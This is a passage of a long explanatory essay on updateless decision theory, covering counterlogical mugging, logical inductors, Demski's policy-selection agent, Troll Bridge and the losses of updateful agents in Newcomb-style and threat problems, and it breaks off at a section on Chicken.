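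Suppose the number is near 10¹⁰⁰, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and awards the $10,000 prize if it is prime. About one number in 230 of that size is prime. The value of paying changes as the agent rules out small factors:

| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| 2 is not a factor | 0.87% | −$12 |
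| Neither 2 nor 3 is a factor | 1.30% | +$32 |
| None of 2, 3 and 5 is a factor | 1.63% | +$64 |
| It is composite | 0% | −$100 |

An agent that fixes its prior after testing for a factor of 2 will refuse. If it first tests for a factor of 3 as well, it will pay, and if it finishes the calculation, it will refuse again. With a coin, the line between ignorance and knowledge is obvious, because no amount of thinking in advance will reveal how it lands. Here every row is a reasonable state of belief for someone who has done that much arithmetic, and nothing marks one of them as the prior. Wyeth's complaint about bad priors is also more serious here, because an agent that is updateless about mathematics could follow a foolish strategy forever after a single mathematical mistake.

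### What would the agent do if the digit were different?

Appel has raised doubts of another kind. He considers a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor with no theorem-prover, so that it learns only from what it conditions on. He conditions it on the opening digits of pi, written in binary, and has Omega offer a mugging over a much later digit. The agent gets $2 if the digit takes one value and it would have paid on the other, and it loses $1 if the digit takes the other value and it pays. If q is the probability it gives to the value that brings the prize, a policy of paying is worth

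2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 dollars.

An agent that knows nothing about the digit has q = 1/2, values paying at 50 cents, and pays. But the universal inductor, in the limit of unlimited running time, becomes nearly certain of the later digit once it has seen enough of the early ones. If q is 0.999, paying is worth almost $2, and the agent adopts a policy of paying at almost no expected cost, because it is nearly certain Omega won't ask. If q is 0.001, paying is worth about −$1, and the agent refuses. Appel regards this as the best possible outcome, since the agent collects real prizes and gives up nothing for the sake of impossible worlds.

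A commenter objected that the puzzle is supposed to involve digits the agent can't work out in advance. That is a fair objection to applying the result to agents with limited computing time. Such an agent chooses its policy before it learns the digit. Omega then has to work out what the agent would do if it computed the digit and got a mathematically impossible answer.

With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "the coin landed tails". It could do the same with "the digit is odd", and the agent would have a definite response to being told this. But a capable agent will check the digit. If the digit is even, the agent can infer that it is inside Omega's prediction and agree to pay, which costs it nothing and wins the prize. If the digit is odd, it refuses. An agent that can check Omega's statement therefore gets every prize and never gives up $100.

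Omega could alter the agent's calculation as well as its input, which Nesov described as surgery on a program. Where the agent's code calls a procedure that computes the digit, Omega replaces the call with the wrong answer and sees what the agent does. This works if the program computes the digit in one identifiable place. Appel argues that a universal inductor has no such place. Some of its traders compute pi by well-known methods and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted numbers, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own work and report an error if anyone tampers with it. To make them all get the digit wrong, Omega would have to falsify every fact connected with the digit, then every fact connected with those, until it had changed all of mathematics. Similarly, if an algorithm relies on a standard theorem about matrices, there is no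 sensible answer to what it would output if the theorem were false.

Omega might change only the obvious calculations. Appel compares two inductors that meet this Omega when the digit really has the value that brings the prize. Most of the influential traders in the first inductor compute pi in obscure ways, so Omega's changes miss them. Inside the prediction, this inductor still believes the true digit and agrees to pay, since agreeing costs it almost nothing. The second inductor uses obvious methods, so the changes convince it that the digit has the other value, and it refuses. The two would act identically in reality, but Omega rewards only the first.

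The outcome depends on how the agent thinks, not just on what it does. The fairness assumption in the proofs about self-modification ruled this out. Appel adds that an Omega of this kind in effect replaces the agent's prior. If someone predicts what you would do if convinced that the moon was about to hit the Earth, you probably can't control what that version of you does. He concludes that these problems have more to do with influencing the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

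Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had discussed a possible definition years earlier. Omega would search for proofs that start from the false statement about the digit. If "the digit is odd, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is odd, so the agent refuses", Omega would conclude that the agent would pay. Another commenter asked why the agent should lose the prize if the digit itself had a very short proof, which the agent could do nothing about. A definition based on proof length still makes the reward depend on how hard the mathematics is for a particular reasoner.

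The most effective answer to Appel is a comment that avoids impossible worlds. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the parity of the 10¹⁰th digit of pi in 10⁵ steps of computation, but everybody can compute it in 10¹⁰⁰ steps. At the start, everyone has 10⁵ steps, and Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Everyone then gets 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent can choose to pay Omega $1.

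Omega doesn't lie or perform surgery here, because it makes its prediction before it knows the digit. If Omega predicts well, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 at the start, and refusing is worth nothing. So at least one counterlogical mugging is well defined, and Appel's objection applies only to predictors that already know the digit. But the digit still has only one value. If it is odd, the agent pays $1 for a prize that nobody playing with that digit could have won. Its reason for paying is still the frequency of even digits elsewhere.

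### Is mathematical uncertainty a separate kind?

Many people who work on updatelessness would like one rule for both kinds of uncertainty. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay, while a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. Yet if the stupid agent had to write a smart one, it would write one that pays. The note suggests that the smart agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators. The smart agent can't simply avoid computing the digit, because it should still compute it if someone offers a plain bet on the answer.

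A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses the example of a safe to argue for treating mathematical and empirical uncertainty alike. The safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and anyone who solves a mathematical problem can work out the combination. Not knowing the fact then feels exactly like not knowing the solution, so it seems arbitrary to pay Omega in one case and not in the other.

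Another commenter replied that an observation in UDT normally shows the agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. A box is full in some of these worlds and empty in others, so an agent that opens it learns which kind it is in and has no reason to revise its estimate of how well each policy does across the collection. But a working calculator shows the same digit of pi in every possible world, so an agent that reads it learns that some of the worlds it had included are impossible, which is a reason to revise that estimate. The commenter thought the agent should probably refuse to pay when the uncertainty is about a digit, but had no settled view of how it should weigh the estimates it held at different times.

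This is a better reason for separating the two than the mere fact that mathematics is necessary. It also explains why the argument about writing a program is weaker here. Whoever writes the program chooses "pay" using an estimate that includes impossible worlds, and would drop those worlds from the calculation if they could see that they were impossible. In contrast, seeing a coin land tails doesn't show that heads was never possible.

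A commenter wanted agents to update on computations but not on observations. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two. He cites *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, in which the philosopher W. V. Quine argued against a clean division between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of how the world is. Quine held that beliefs form a web, and that evidence bears on the whole web. Soto accepts that the philosophical point may not matter in practice, since all sufficiently capable agents might classify information the same way.

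The commenter did not think the proposal was vague. Given a prior over universes and an observation channel, an agent can be updateless about what it observes through the channel and update on what it calculates internally. Different agents don't need to draw the line in the same place, because they can discuss the edge cases with each other. A second commenter explained the distinction using an agent with unlimited computing power, which could settle every mathematical question by itself but would still have to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

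The commenter's definition is precise, but it has a strange consequence for calculators. If an agent reads an odd digit from a calculator's display, the digit comes through the observation channel, so the agent ignores it and pays Omega. If the agent does the same calculation in its head, it refuses to pay. The test of unlimited computing power avoids this problem, since the digit counts as mathematical however the agent learns it. But the test is harder to apply to coins, because an agent that knew the laws of physics and the exact starting conditions of a toss might be able to calculate how the coin would land. Whether the coin counts as mathematical would then depend on what else the agent knew. These problems don't cast doubt on the ordinary cases, but a designer has to choose where the boundary goes.

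Soto is more worried about other agents. Even if they all agreed on the boundary, some might gain an advantage by refusing to update on computations, for example by committing to a hard line in bargaining before thinking about how others would respond. The commenter suggested that an agent that does update could protect itself in particular cases by making its own commitments. Soto answered that the agent would have to make these commitments before it had thought much about anything, so they might be bad. The commenter agreed that this was no real solution and was willing to accept that the agent would sometimes lose out.

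## Has anyone designed an agent that is updateless about mathematics?

Several people have tried, and the most fully specified design is updateless about only some mathematics. The obvious plan is to replace the perfect Bayesian reasoner that supplies UDT's probabilities with a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to take over from all-knowing reasoners in theoretical models. But UDT needs a prior to go back to, and it is hard to find one in a logical inductor.

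### Uncertain about the wrong thing

Scott Garrabrant first looked for a prior in the universal inductor, the variant of logical induction that Appel tested on digits of pi. *Universal Inductors* defines it as a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits and presents it as a step towards a logically updateless UDT. Each string can represent a complete world, with one bit for whether each sentence is true.

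The agent he built on this has two parts. A deductive process derives logical facts, and a decision process chooses a policy, which maps the facts the deductive process might derive to an action. The decision process scores each policy by its expected utility over the worlds in which the agent follows it. The agent then applies the highest-scoring policy to the facts the deductive process did derive.

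In a counterlogical mugging, this agent was meant to weigh worlds in which the digit of pi is different. Garrabrant found that a powerful universal inductor gives those worlds almost no weight. A short program can print pi forever, but a program that prints pi with one wrong digit must also specify that digit's position. For most positions near the millionth, that takes about 20 extra bits, which cuts the weight by a factor of about a million. This is also why the inductor can predict later digits from earlier ones without the axioms of arithmetic.

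The agent was uncertain about which theory describes its world, whereas a counterlogical mugging requires uncertainty about the output of a particular computation. The agent could still compute the digit used in the mugging without being told the axioms.

### The $10 that the agent never takes

An ordinary logical inductor is uncertain about computations, but Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two further problems with using one to make decisions. One of them arises even in a simple choice between taking $5 and taking $10, where the agent's utility is the amount it takes. The agent uses its inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate.

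Suppose one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders are too poor to move the prices back, so the agent takes the $5. The trader wins its first bet. Its second bet applied only if the agent took the $10, so it is void and the trader gets its stake back. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same in every later round.

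A market corrects mistakes that cost traders money, but traders lose nothing from a mistake about an action that the agent never takes. One reader suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum, but that wouldn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, not if the market merely gives that action some probability. The $5 and $10 case can be solved more easily by making the inductor certain of whatever it has already proved, but this works only when the agent can prove what each action would bring.

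The usual fix is exploration, where the agent picks a random action in a small fraction of rounds. The rich trader then loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly all the remaining rounds. But a random action could be disastrous, and exploration can also mislead the agent when someone is predicting it.

Suppose the agent keeps what it takes and also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to it taking the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it earns about $105 a round. When it explores and takes the $10, the bonus is unchanged, so the agent earns about $110. It concludes that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor notices the change, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with about $10 a round. This kind of agent also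 learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it.

### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would fix the bonus example, but Garrabrant's other obstacle would remain. In each round, the agent learns a random bit before acting, and the predictor learns it much later. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

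| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes the $10. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, and when it is 1, the agent can no longer influence what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

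Garrabrant thinks this structure is common. Like Alice hiding her Low cards, a person with nothing to hide may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, to protect the secrets they have at other times. He says poker is all about the same thing. A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by choosing a policy using the prior it held before learning the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, because its beliefs don't come from conditioning a fixed prior on evidence.

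### Averaging over a sequence of problems

Abram Demski asked in May 2017 whether solving the problem of untaken actions would also make logical updatelessness possible. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the agent has a trustworthy set of axioms, here called C, from which it can prove what it would have earned by following a different strategy. Nobody knows how to write C, but an agent that had it would take the $10, because C correctly implies that it would get $10. C alone wouldn't make the agent pay in a counterlogical mugging, because if the digit is odd, C correctly implies that paying loses $100.

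Demski therefore had the agent judge strategies by their record over an infinite sequence of problems, such as one mugging for each digit of pi. At each problem, the agent does the following:

1. It works out which strategy it used last time.
2. Using C, it calculates what each strategy on a finite list would have earned on average over the problems so far.
3. If another strategy's average beats the current one's by more than a small margin ε, it switches to the strategy with the highest average. Otherwise it keeps the current one.
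4. It does what the chosen strategy prescribes.

If half the digits are even, paying averages $4,950, so the agent pays even when it knows the digit. Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy on the list, under two conditions. Each strategy's average must converge, and the effects of early choices must fade, so that two strategies that eventually make the same choices have the same long-run average. Once the averages have converged, no strategy's average can rise more than ε above the current one's, so the agent stops switching.

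The theorem doesn't specify which sequence to use. If the sequence contains only the digits for which Omega asks for money, the same agent refuses to pay, although the offer is the same. Demski compares the sequence to UDT's prior, since both set the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggests using the broader sequence when in doubt, but did not expect anyone to find a universal one. The agent also does badly if one early decision has permanent effects, because it ignores them.

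### Letting an early stage choose the program

By the end of 2017, Demski had a design that doesn't need C. *Predictable Exploration* had already outlined the idea and called it a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives the full algorithm.

An ordinary agent facing problem number n would run its inductor to day n and choose the action that looks best by that day's prices. Demski's agent uses an earlier day as well, m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. His example is f(n) = log n. A policy is now a program that takes all the prices on day n and returns an action. The agent proceeds as follows:

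1. Run the inductor to day m.
2. For each policy p on a list, find the early estimate E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p), which is the expected utility of using p in a problem x whose early day is m.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate or, in a few pseudorandomly chosen rounds, any policy on the list.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that it returns.

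The estimate is about an unspecified problem x because n may be so large that nobody in the early market has traded a sentence about it. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, day 20 is the early day for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, so the agent is in effect choosing one policy for about a million problems. Demski says this design improves on his previous one because nobody has to place the decision in an arbitrary sequence. That is only partly true, because the numbering still determines which problems share an early day.

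The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too fast, it would always contain many new policies with inaccurate estimates, and the agent would tend to choose those whose estimates were too high. Slower growth gives traders time to identify the overestimated policies and bet against them.

This design partly solves both of Garrabrant's problems. The agent explores whole policies, so it learns what happens when it takes the $10. A predictor that runs the inductor beyond day m can also work out when the agent is exploring and which policy it has picked, so the predictions change with the policy. In the problem with the random bit, an agent that chooses its policy before learning the bit can take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1. In a counterlogical mugging, the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute by day m.

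### Agent Simulates Predictor

The clearest test is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. As before, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can run the inductor to day n, but the predictor must stop at an earlier day, g(n). The predictor fills the opaque box if the inductor's prices on day g(n) give a probability of at least 95% that the agent will take only the opaque box.

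The predictor has less computing power than the agent, but if the agent settles into a habit, the predictor learns to predict it. The agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation and find out whether the opaque box is full before it chooses.

This ability harms an agent that decides by its latest beliefs, because the agent now effectively knows what is in the opaque box. It takes both boxes, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets only $1,000.

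Demski's agent chooses its policy on day f(n). If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it can expect the predictor to rerun this early stage and see which policy it chose. It expects the box to be full if its policy is to take one box and empty if its policy is to take both, so it chooses to take one. Later it computes that the box is full, but its policy doesn't depend on this information, so it still takes one box and collects $1,000,000.

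The agent could even exploit the 95% threshold by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, which would keep the opaque box full and earn almost $50 more on average. If the predictor instead put in $1,000,000 multiplied by the agent's probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing would cost the agent $10,000 and bring in $10, so it would always take one box.

A similar test is less abstract. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that already knows it exists has no further reason to plant. Demski's agent will plant them if it chooses its policy before it can deduce that it exists, but it can't choose that early if its builder includes its existence among its axioms.

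### The price of choosing early

If the predictor's day comes before the agent's early day, the agent already knows whether the box is full when it chooses its policy, and it takes both boxes. It can deal with weaker predictors by using a slower f, and in the same way it can pay in muggings over easier digits. But a slower f also means that a less competent mathematician makes the choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the inductor's prices are mostly noise until day 100:

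| f(n) | Early day for problem one million | First problem chosen with sensible prices |
|---|---|---|
| √n | Day 1,000 | About number 10,000 |
| log₂ n | About day 20 | About number 10³⁰ |
| log₂ log₂ n | About day 4 | A number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits |

In problem one million, a predictor that stops at day 500 is too weak to predict the agent that uses √n, which takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The agent that uses log₂ n chooses early enough to benefit from this predictor, but at day 20 its estimates are still noise, so it may not realise that one-boxing is better. All the good results concern the agent's behaviour in the limit, and they don't rule out bad choices before its early estimates become sensible.

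Demski considers this a real trade-off, not a defect specific to his algorithm, because an agent that pays in muggings over easy digits must take some very odd mathematical possibilities seriously. He complains that the algorithm gives no help in choosing f, which makes it "just a dirty trick". Wei Dai proposed a similar scheme, UDT2, in 2011. He worries that if there were several AI builders, each would have an incentive to let its system commit after less thought than would otherwise be best, so that the others had to respond to its commitments.

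No choice of f solves one problem, called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if it crosses because it is exploring. Crossing deliberately is therefore safe, but the agent can talk itself out of it:

1. Suppose the early stage has a proof that crossing leads to 0. It will then choose a policy of staying.
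2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does get 0.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, crossing leads to 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such a statement about its own proofs can also prove the conclusion. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays.

A slower f only delays when the early stage finds this proof. Demski presented the argument as an unchecked sketch. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it works if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose all its wealth once the theorem-prover showed that crossing was bad, at least in inductors that become certain of a statement as soon as they prove it.

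Policy selection may also fail to give an agent the kind of self-trust people want. Demski thinks it likely that the chosen policy would not choose to replace itself with another equally fast one, because it could look up what the other policy would do and do the same. But once chosen, the policy is fixed, and whether it considers better policies depends on how clever it happens to be. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still agree with its earlier self.

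### The 2023 report

Martín Soto worked on the problem with Demski during a research fellowship in the summer of 2023. Soto lists the resulting technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, as a working paper by himself, Demski and Alex Appel. The report sets out several requirements for a logically updateless agent, including "no existential regret" and a tiling result, which would show that the agent doesn't need commitments.

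The tiling requirement conflicts with making sensible decisions. Soto thinks that a decision theory never needs commitments if and only if no information can harm it, and he is fairly sure that only complete updatelessness achieves this. An agent that was completely updateless about mathematics would rely permanently on the beliefs it had before doing any. He regards this as clearly bad, so he doesn't think anyone can meet the requirement for every possible prior. The commenter who wanted agents to update on all computations found "no existential regret" attractive, but was willing to give up some of the requirements.

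The report also explored a way to soften the trade-off in policy selection. The researcher Richard Ngo later suggested something similar in a comment on Demski's essay. At a very early stage, f(f(n)), the agent would decide how to use stage f(n), where it would decide how to use stage n. Soto replied that extra stages give the agent more protection against learning too much too soon, but also mean that it makes its first choice with even less information. The question of how fast f should grow remains.

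Soto goes further and argues that no general solution is possible. To know which information to ignore, an agent must either have thought long and hard, in which case it has already updated on what it learned, or have started with a lucky prior. The remaining question is which schedules work well for the priors and situations that people actually have. Demski also told Ngo that he would rather respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI system too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, and one too updateful could miss chances to cooperate.

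In 2025, Demski and colleagues reported that the 2023 work had found extra conditions on an inductor's beliefs that let one specify a version of UDT. They judged that version "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### Treating tomorrow's prices as an observation

*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper that contains the proofs about self-modification, also sketches a newer approach. The aim is an agent that chooses by its earliest beliefs but acts as if it had updated on later mathematics, except where it has a good reason not to. Stating this exactly requires a definition of what an agent observes when it merely thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues take the observation to be the agent's complete state of belief, because a list of newly proved theorems would leave out changes in its guesses about unproved statements. A policy then gives an action for every state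 of belief the agent might reach.

A logical inductor's state of belief is a list of prices. Even ten sentences, priced to the nearest cent, have about 10²⁰ possible lists, including inconsistent ones. A sentence that spells out tomorrow's full list is also much longer than any sentence in today's market, so the inductor gives it no price, and UDT can't average over observations that have no probability.

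Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to supply the missing probabilities, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. He calls it Bayesian Logical Induction. It uses the fact that one can assign any prices to these very long sentences without making the market exploitable. Eisenstat chooses them so that the agent trusts its future self. If Q is a possible price list for tomorrow and Q[φ] is the price it gives to the sentence φ, then

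- today's probability of φ, given that tomorrow's list will be Q, is Q[φ];
- today's probability of φ is Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q[φ], summed over the possible lists.

Suppose a sentence has a probability of 50% today, and its price tomorrow will be either 80 cents or 40 cents. The agent must give the higher price a probability of 25%, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Tomorrow, the agent conditions on the list it sees, and its beliefs become the inductor's new prices. Eisenstat thus turns the inductor's price changes into ordinary Bayesian updates, which gives UDT an earlier distribution to go back to.

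In a counterlogical mugging, the agent might expect that tomorrow's price for "the digit is odd" is equally likely to be $1 or $0. It then values the policy "pay if the price is $1" at $4,950, as it would if the mugging used a coin flip.

Eisenstat's conditions don't guarantee such reasonable expectations. An agent would also satisfy them if it were certain that tomorrow's prices would be the same as today's, apart from rounding. It would then assign zero probability to every price list on which it had learned the digit, and the updateless rule wouldn't constrain what it did there. Demski and colleagues find this solution unsatisfying, partly because the inductor's ordinary prices probably don't support such certainty.

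The agent must also be able to judge what would happen if it responded to a given price list in a given way, and that claim is also too long for the market to price. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions to carry knowledge over from short sentences to long ones. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second, proposed by Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the general claim itself, however long the instance is to describe. An agent confident that Omega predicts correctly in every mugging would then have to expect a correct prediction in a mugging too complicated for its market to have considered.

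They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 handle uncertainty about mathematics. They have not proved this, and they expect that any tiling theorems it made possible would still be "woefully unrealistic".

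## What does an agent lose by updating on everything?

In many problems, an agent that updates on everything it learns does as well as an updateless one. It does worse when someone decides how to treat it by predicting what it will do later, and the losses can be large. The difficulty of designing a logically updateless agent matters more because of these losses.

### Boxes, a rescue and a threat

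Take Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An updateful agent, whether causal or evidential, takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it finds the large box full only when she makes a mistake. On average it wins

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An agent that takes only the large box when it is full, and both boxes otherwise, wins an average of $990,010. The updateful agent wins $979,010 less on average.

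The philosopher Derek Parfit described a rescue with the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. Once in the city, an updateful agent gains nothing by paying, so it won't pay. If it knows this in the desert, it can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it behind 99% of the time and its average loss is $990,000. An agent that would pay loses $1,000 when the driver believes it and $1,000,000 when she mistakes its honest promise for a lie, for an average loss of $10,990. The difference is again $979,010.

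Many people who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money is most vivid in Newcomb's problem and death is most vivid in the hitchhiker's, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They conclude that such changeable intuitions deserve little trust. The same doubt applies to the intuition in favor of paying the driver, which may come from gratitude that the payoffs leave out.

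An updateful agent also attracts threats. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher who can predict an automated stock trader builds a virus that will crash the market unless the trader sends $100 million within a day. A crash would cost each of them at least $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus only when quite sure that the trader will pay. Once the virus is released, an updateful trader pays because it would lose more in a crash. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the trader were going to refuse.

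Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes misjudges the trader. If a trader that would pay always receives the threat, refusing costs less on average as long as a trader that would refuse has less than a two-thirds chance of being attacked.

These cases are better evidence against updating than counterfactual mugging is. If the predictor, the driver and the researcher never make mistakes, the agent with the better policy always ends up better off, and no version of it loses so that another can gain. *Two Types of Updatelessness* regards updateless choices that are good however the probabilities change as much more objectively good than ones that depend on a particular gamble. Wyeth's worry about bad priors applies less here, because the agent needs only a roughly correct estimate of how well others can predict it.

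Not everyone accepts that the sums show a fault in the agent. Schwarz describes the argument as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this measure. They favour functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. They imagine a beloved daughter and say everyone could agree that it would be good news to hear that she follows the theory. It would be strange, they argue, if the correct theory of rationality were a different one that left her worse off.

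MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the best theory for an agent to follow depends on the world she is in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. The fairness condition rules out this example because people in it are punished for how they think rather than what they do. But his distinction between the best act and the best policy doesn't depend on the example.

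### When a free look costs money

In an ordinary decision, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always act as it would have without the information. An updateful agent may be unable to do this. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example based on Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing.

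An evidential agent that doesn't look will take one box. If it looks, it will take both, whatever it finds, and it knows this in advance. The cost of looking depends on what the agent treats as evidence about the box. It may consider only the action it is about to take, or it may consider its whole plan:

| Plan | Value if only the next action is evidence | Value if the whole plan is evidence |
|---|---|---|
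| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, then take one box whatever is inside | $500,000 | $990,000 |

In the middle column, the agent starts with even odds that the box is full, and deciding to look doesn't change them. Looking and taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so the agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid a free look. In the last column, an agent that plans to take both boxes expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so looking costs it $979,000. A causal agent doesn't mind looking, but only because it takes both boxes either way.

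The plan in the last row of the table would solve the problem, but an evidential agent can't carry it out, because once it has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. An updateless agent can look and still take one box, so looking does it no harm.

This result is general. If someone offers an updateless agent a free observation, the agent can still follow any policy it had before by ignoring the observation. Its best policy with the observation is therefore at least as good as its best policy without it. The argument assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's knowledge itself. If Omega fined everyone who looked in the box, looking would cost an updateless agent money too.

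### What binding in advance recovers

If an updateful agent can bind itself for free before the predictor examines it, it avoids the whole loss in the transparent boxes. But binding may be expensive. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract for the closed-box problem that costs $300,000 and adds a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made her prediction. The penalty then makes it take one box, and it ends up with $700,000. Without the contract it would average only $11,000, but an agent that needs no contract averages $990,000.

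An agent that can rewrite itself may need to do so only once. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a causal agent would write if it expected the new agent to face Newcomb's problem. Suppose the causal agent writes the new code at 7 p.m. The new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it after 7 p.m., but takes both if she made her prediction earlier, because the causal agent saw no way to influence an earlier prediction.

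This leaves it open to some threats. Suppose the researcher with the virus is using a copy of the trader's code from before the trader could change itself. A causal trader can now bind itself to refuse for free. It declines, because binding itself wouldn't change the researcher's copy, and refusing would cost an extra $50 million if the threat came. The researcher can predict this from the old code, and so makes the threat.

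An evidential trader would bind itself in the same situation, because doing so is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal. "Son of EDT" is the agent an evidential reasoner would turn itself into if it could choose a policy for its whole future using everything it knows now. Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that Son of EDT may be all we need. It should do well on any predictor problem it expected to face, which he thinks is arguably the reasonable thing to ask. He doesn't see why it should act much less reasonably than an updateless agent, except perhaps around the time of its creation.

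Wyeth calls Son of EDT roughly equivalent to the version of evidential theory that treats the whole plan as evidence, but the two differ in the free look case. Everitt and colleagues consider only plans that the agent will still want to follow at each step, which rules out looking and then taking one box. An agent that can rewrite itself can make itself follow that plan.

Wyeth also points out that people who debate decision theory use everything they know about agents in this universe to work out which policy would make the best agent. If they reason as Bayesians, they are doing what an evidential agent does when it designs its successor, so he questions whether they could arrive at a better theory than Son of EDT. But this argument doesn't establish what Son of EDT is like. It might be updateless about everything that happens after its creation.

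Wyeth admits that the scheme feels "highly heuristic and ramshackle". An evidential agent doesn't endorse its own rule, so it may modify itself in increasingly strange ways and end up with a policy that nobody understands. It may also start doing this while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth hopes that it would have to do a lot of mathematics before deciding to rewrite itself, and could then use that mathematics to choose the new policy. He adds that giving a new agent the means to modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory. Others complain that the name is uninformative, because we can't work out how the successor behaves without first working out what EDT would choose to become. One reply is that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself.

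### What binding cannot recover

Neither kind of successor helps with a problem whose outcome the agent already knew when it rewrote itself. An agent whose first experience is seeing the two transparent boxes has had no time to commit to taking only the large one. It therefore takes both, and a predictor who studied its code beforehand will usually have left the large box empty.

An agent that binds itself case by case also loses whenever it fails to think of a case in advance, as in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. It could avoid this by resolving to do whatever it would have bound itself to do, judging by its present beliefs. But it would then be relying on those beliefs for sensible probabilities of situations it has never imagined.

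Some agents cannot bind themselves. The traveller in the desert may understand the problem perfectly and still have nobody to witness a contract. For reasons like these, Yudkowsky and Soares consider relying on special commitments inelegant, expensive and impractical. They prefer an agent that acts as it would have committed to act.

A designer can manage most of these gaps, though. If a predictor will examine the agent before it first runs, the designer can build in the commitment. The remaining losses mostly come from bargains over things that the agent and the designer both knew beforehand, and the designer has no more reason than the agent to honour those. Wyeth's case is therefore strong if the agent rewrites itself early, but not before it knows enough to choose well.

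### Chicken and the race to commit

Bargaining is harder, because the other side can make commitments too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. The payoffs below are for illustration, with the first driver's listed first:

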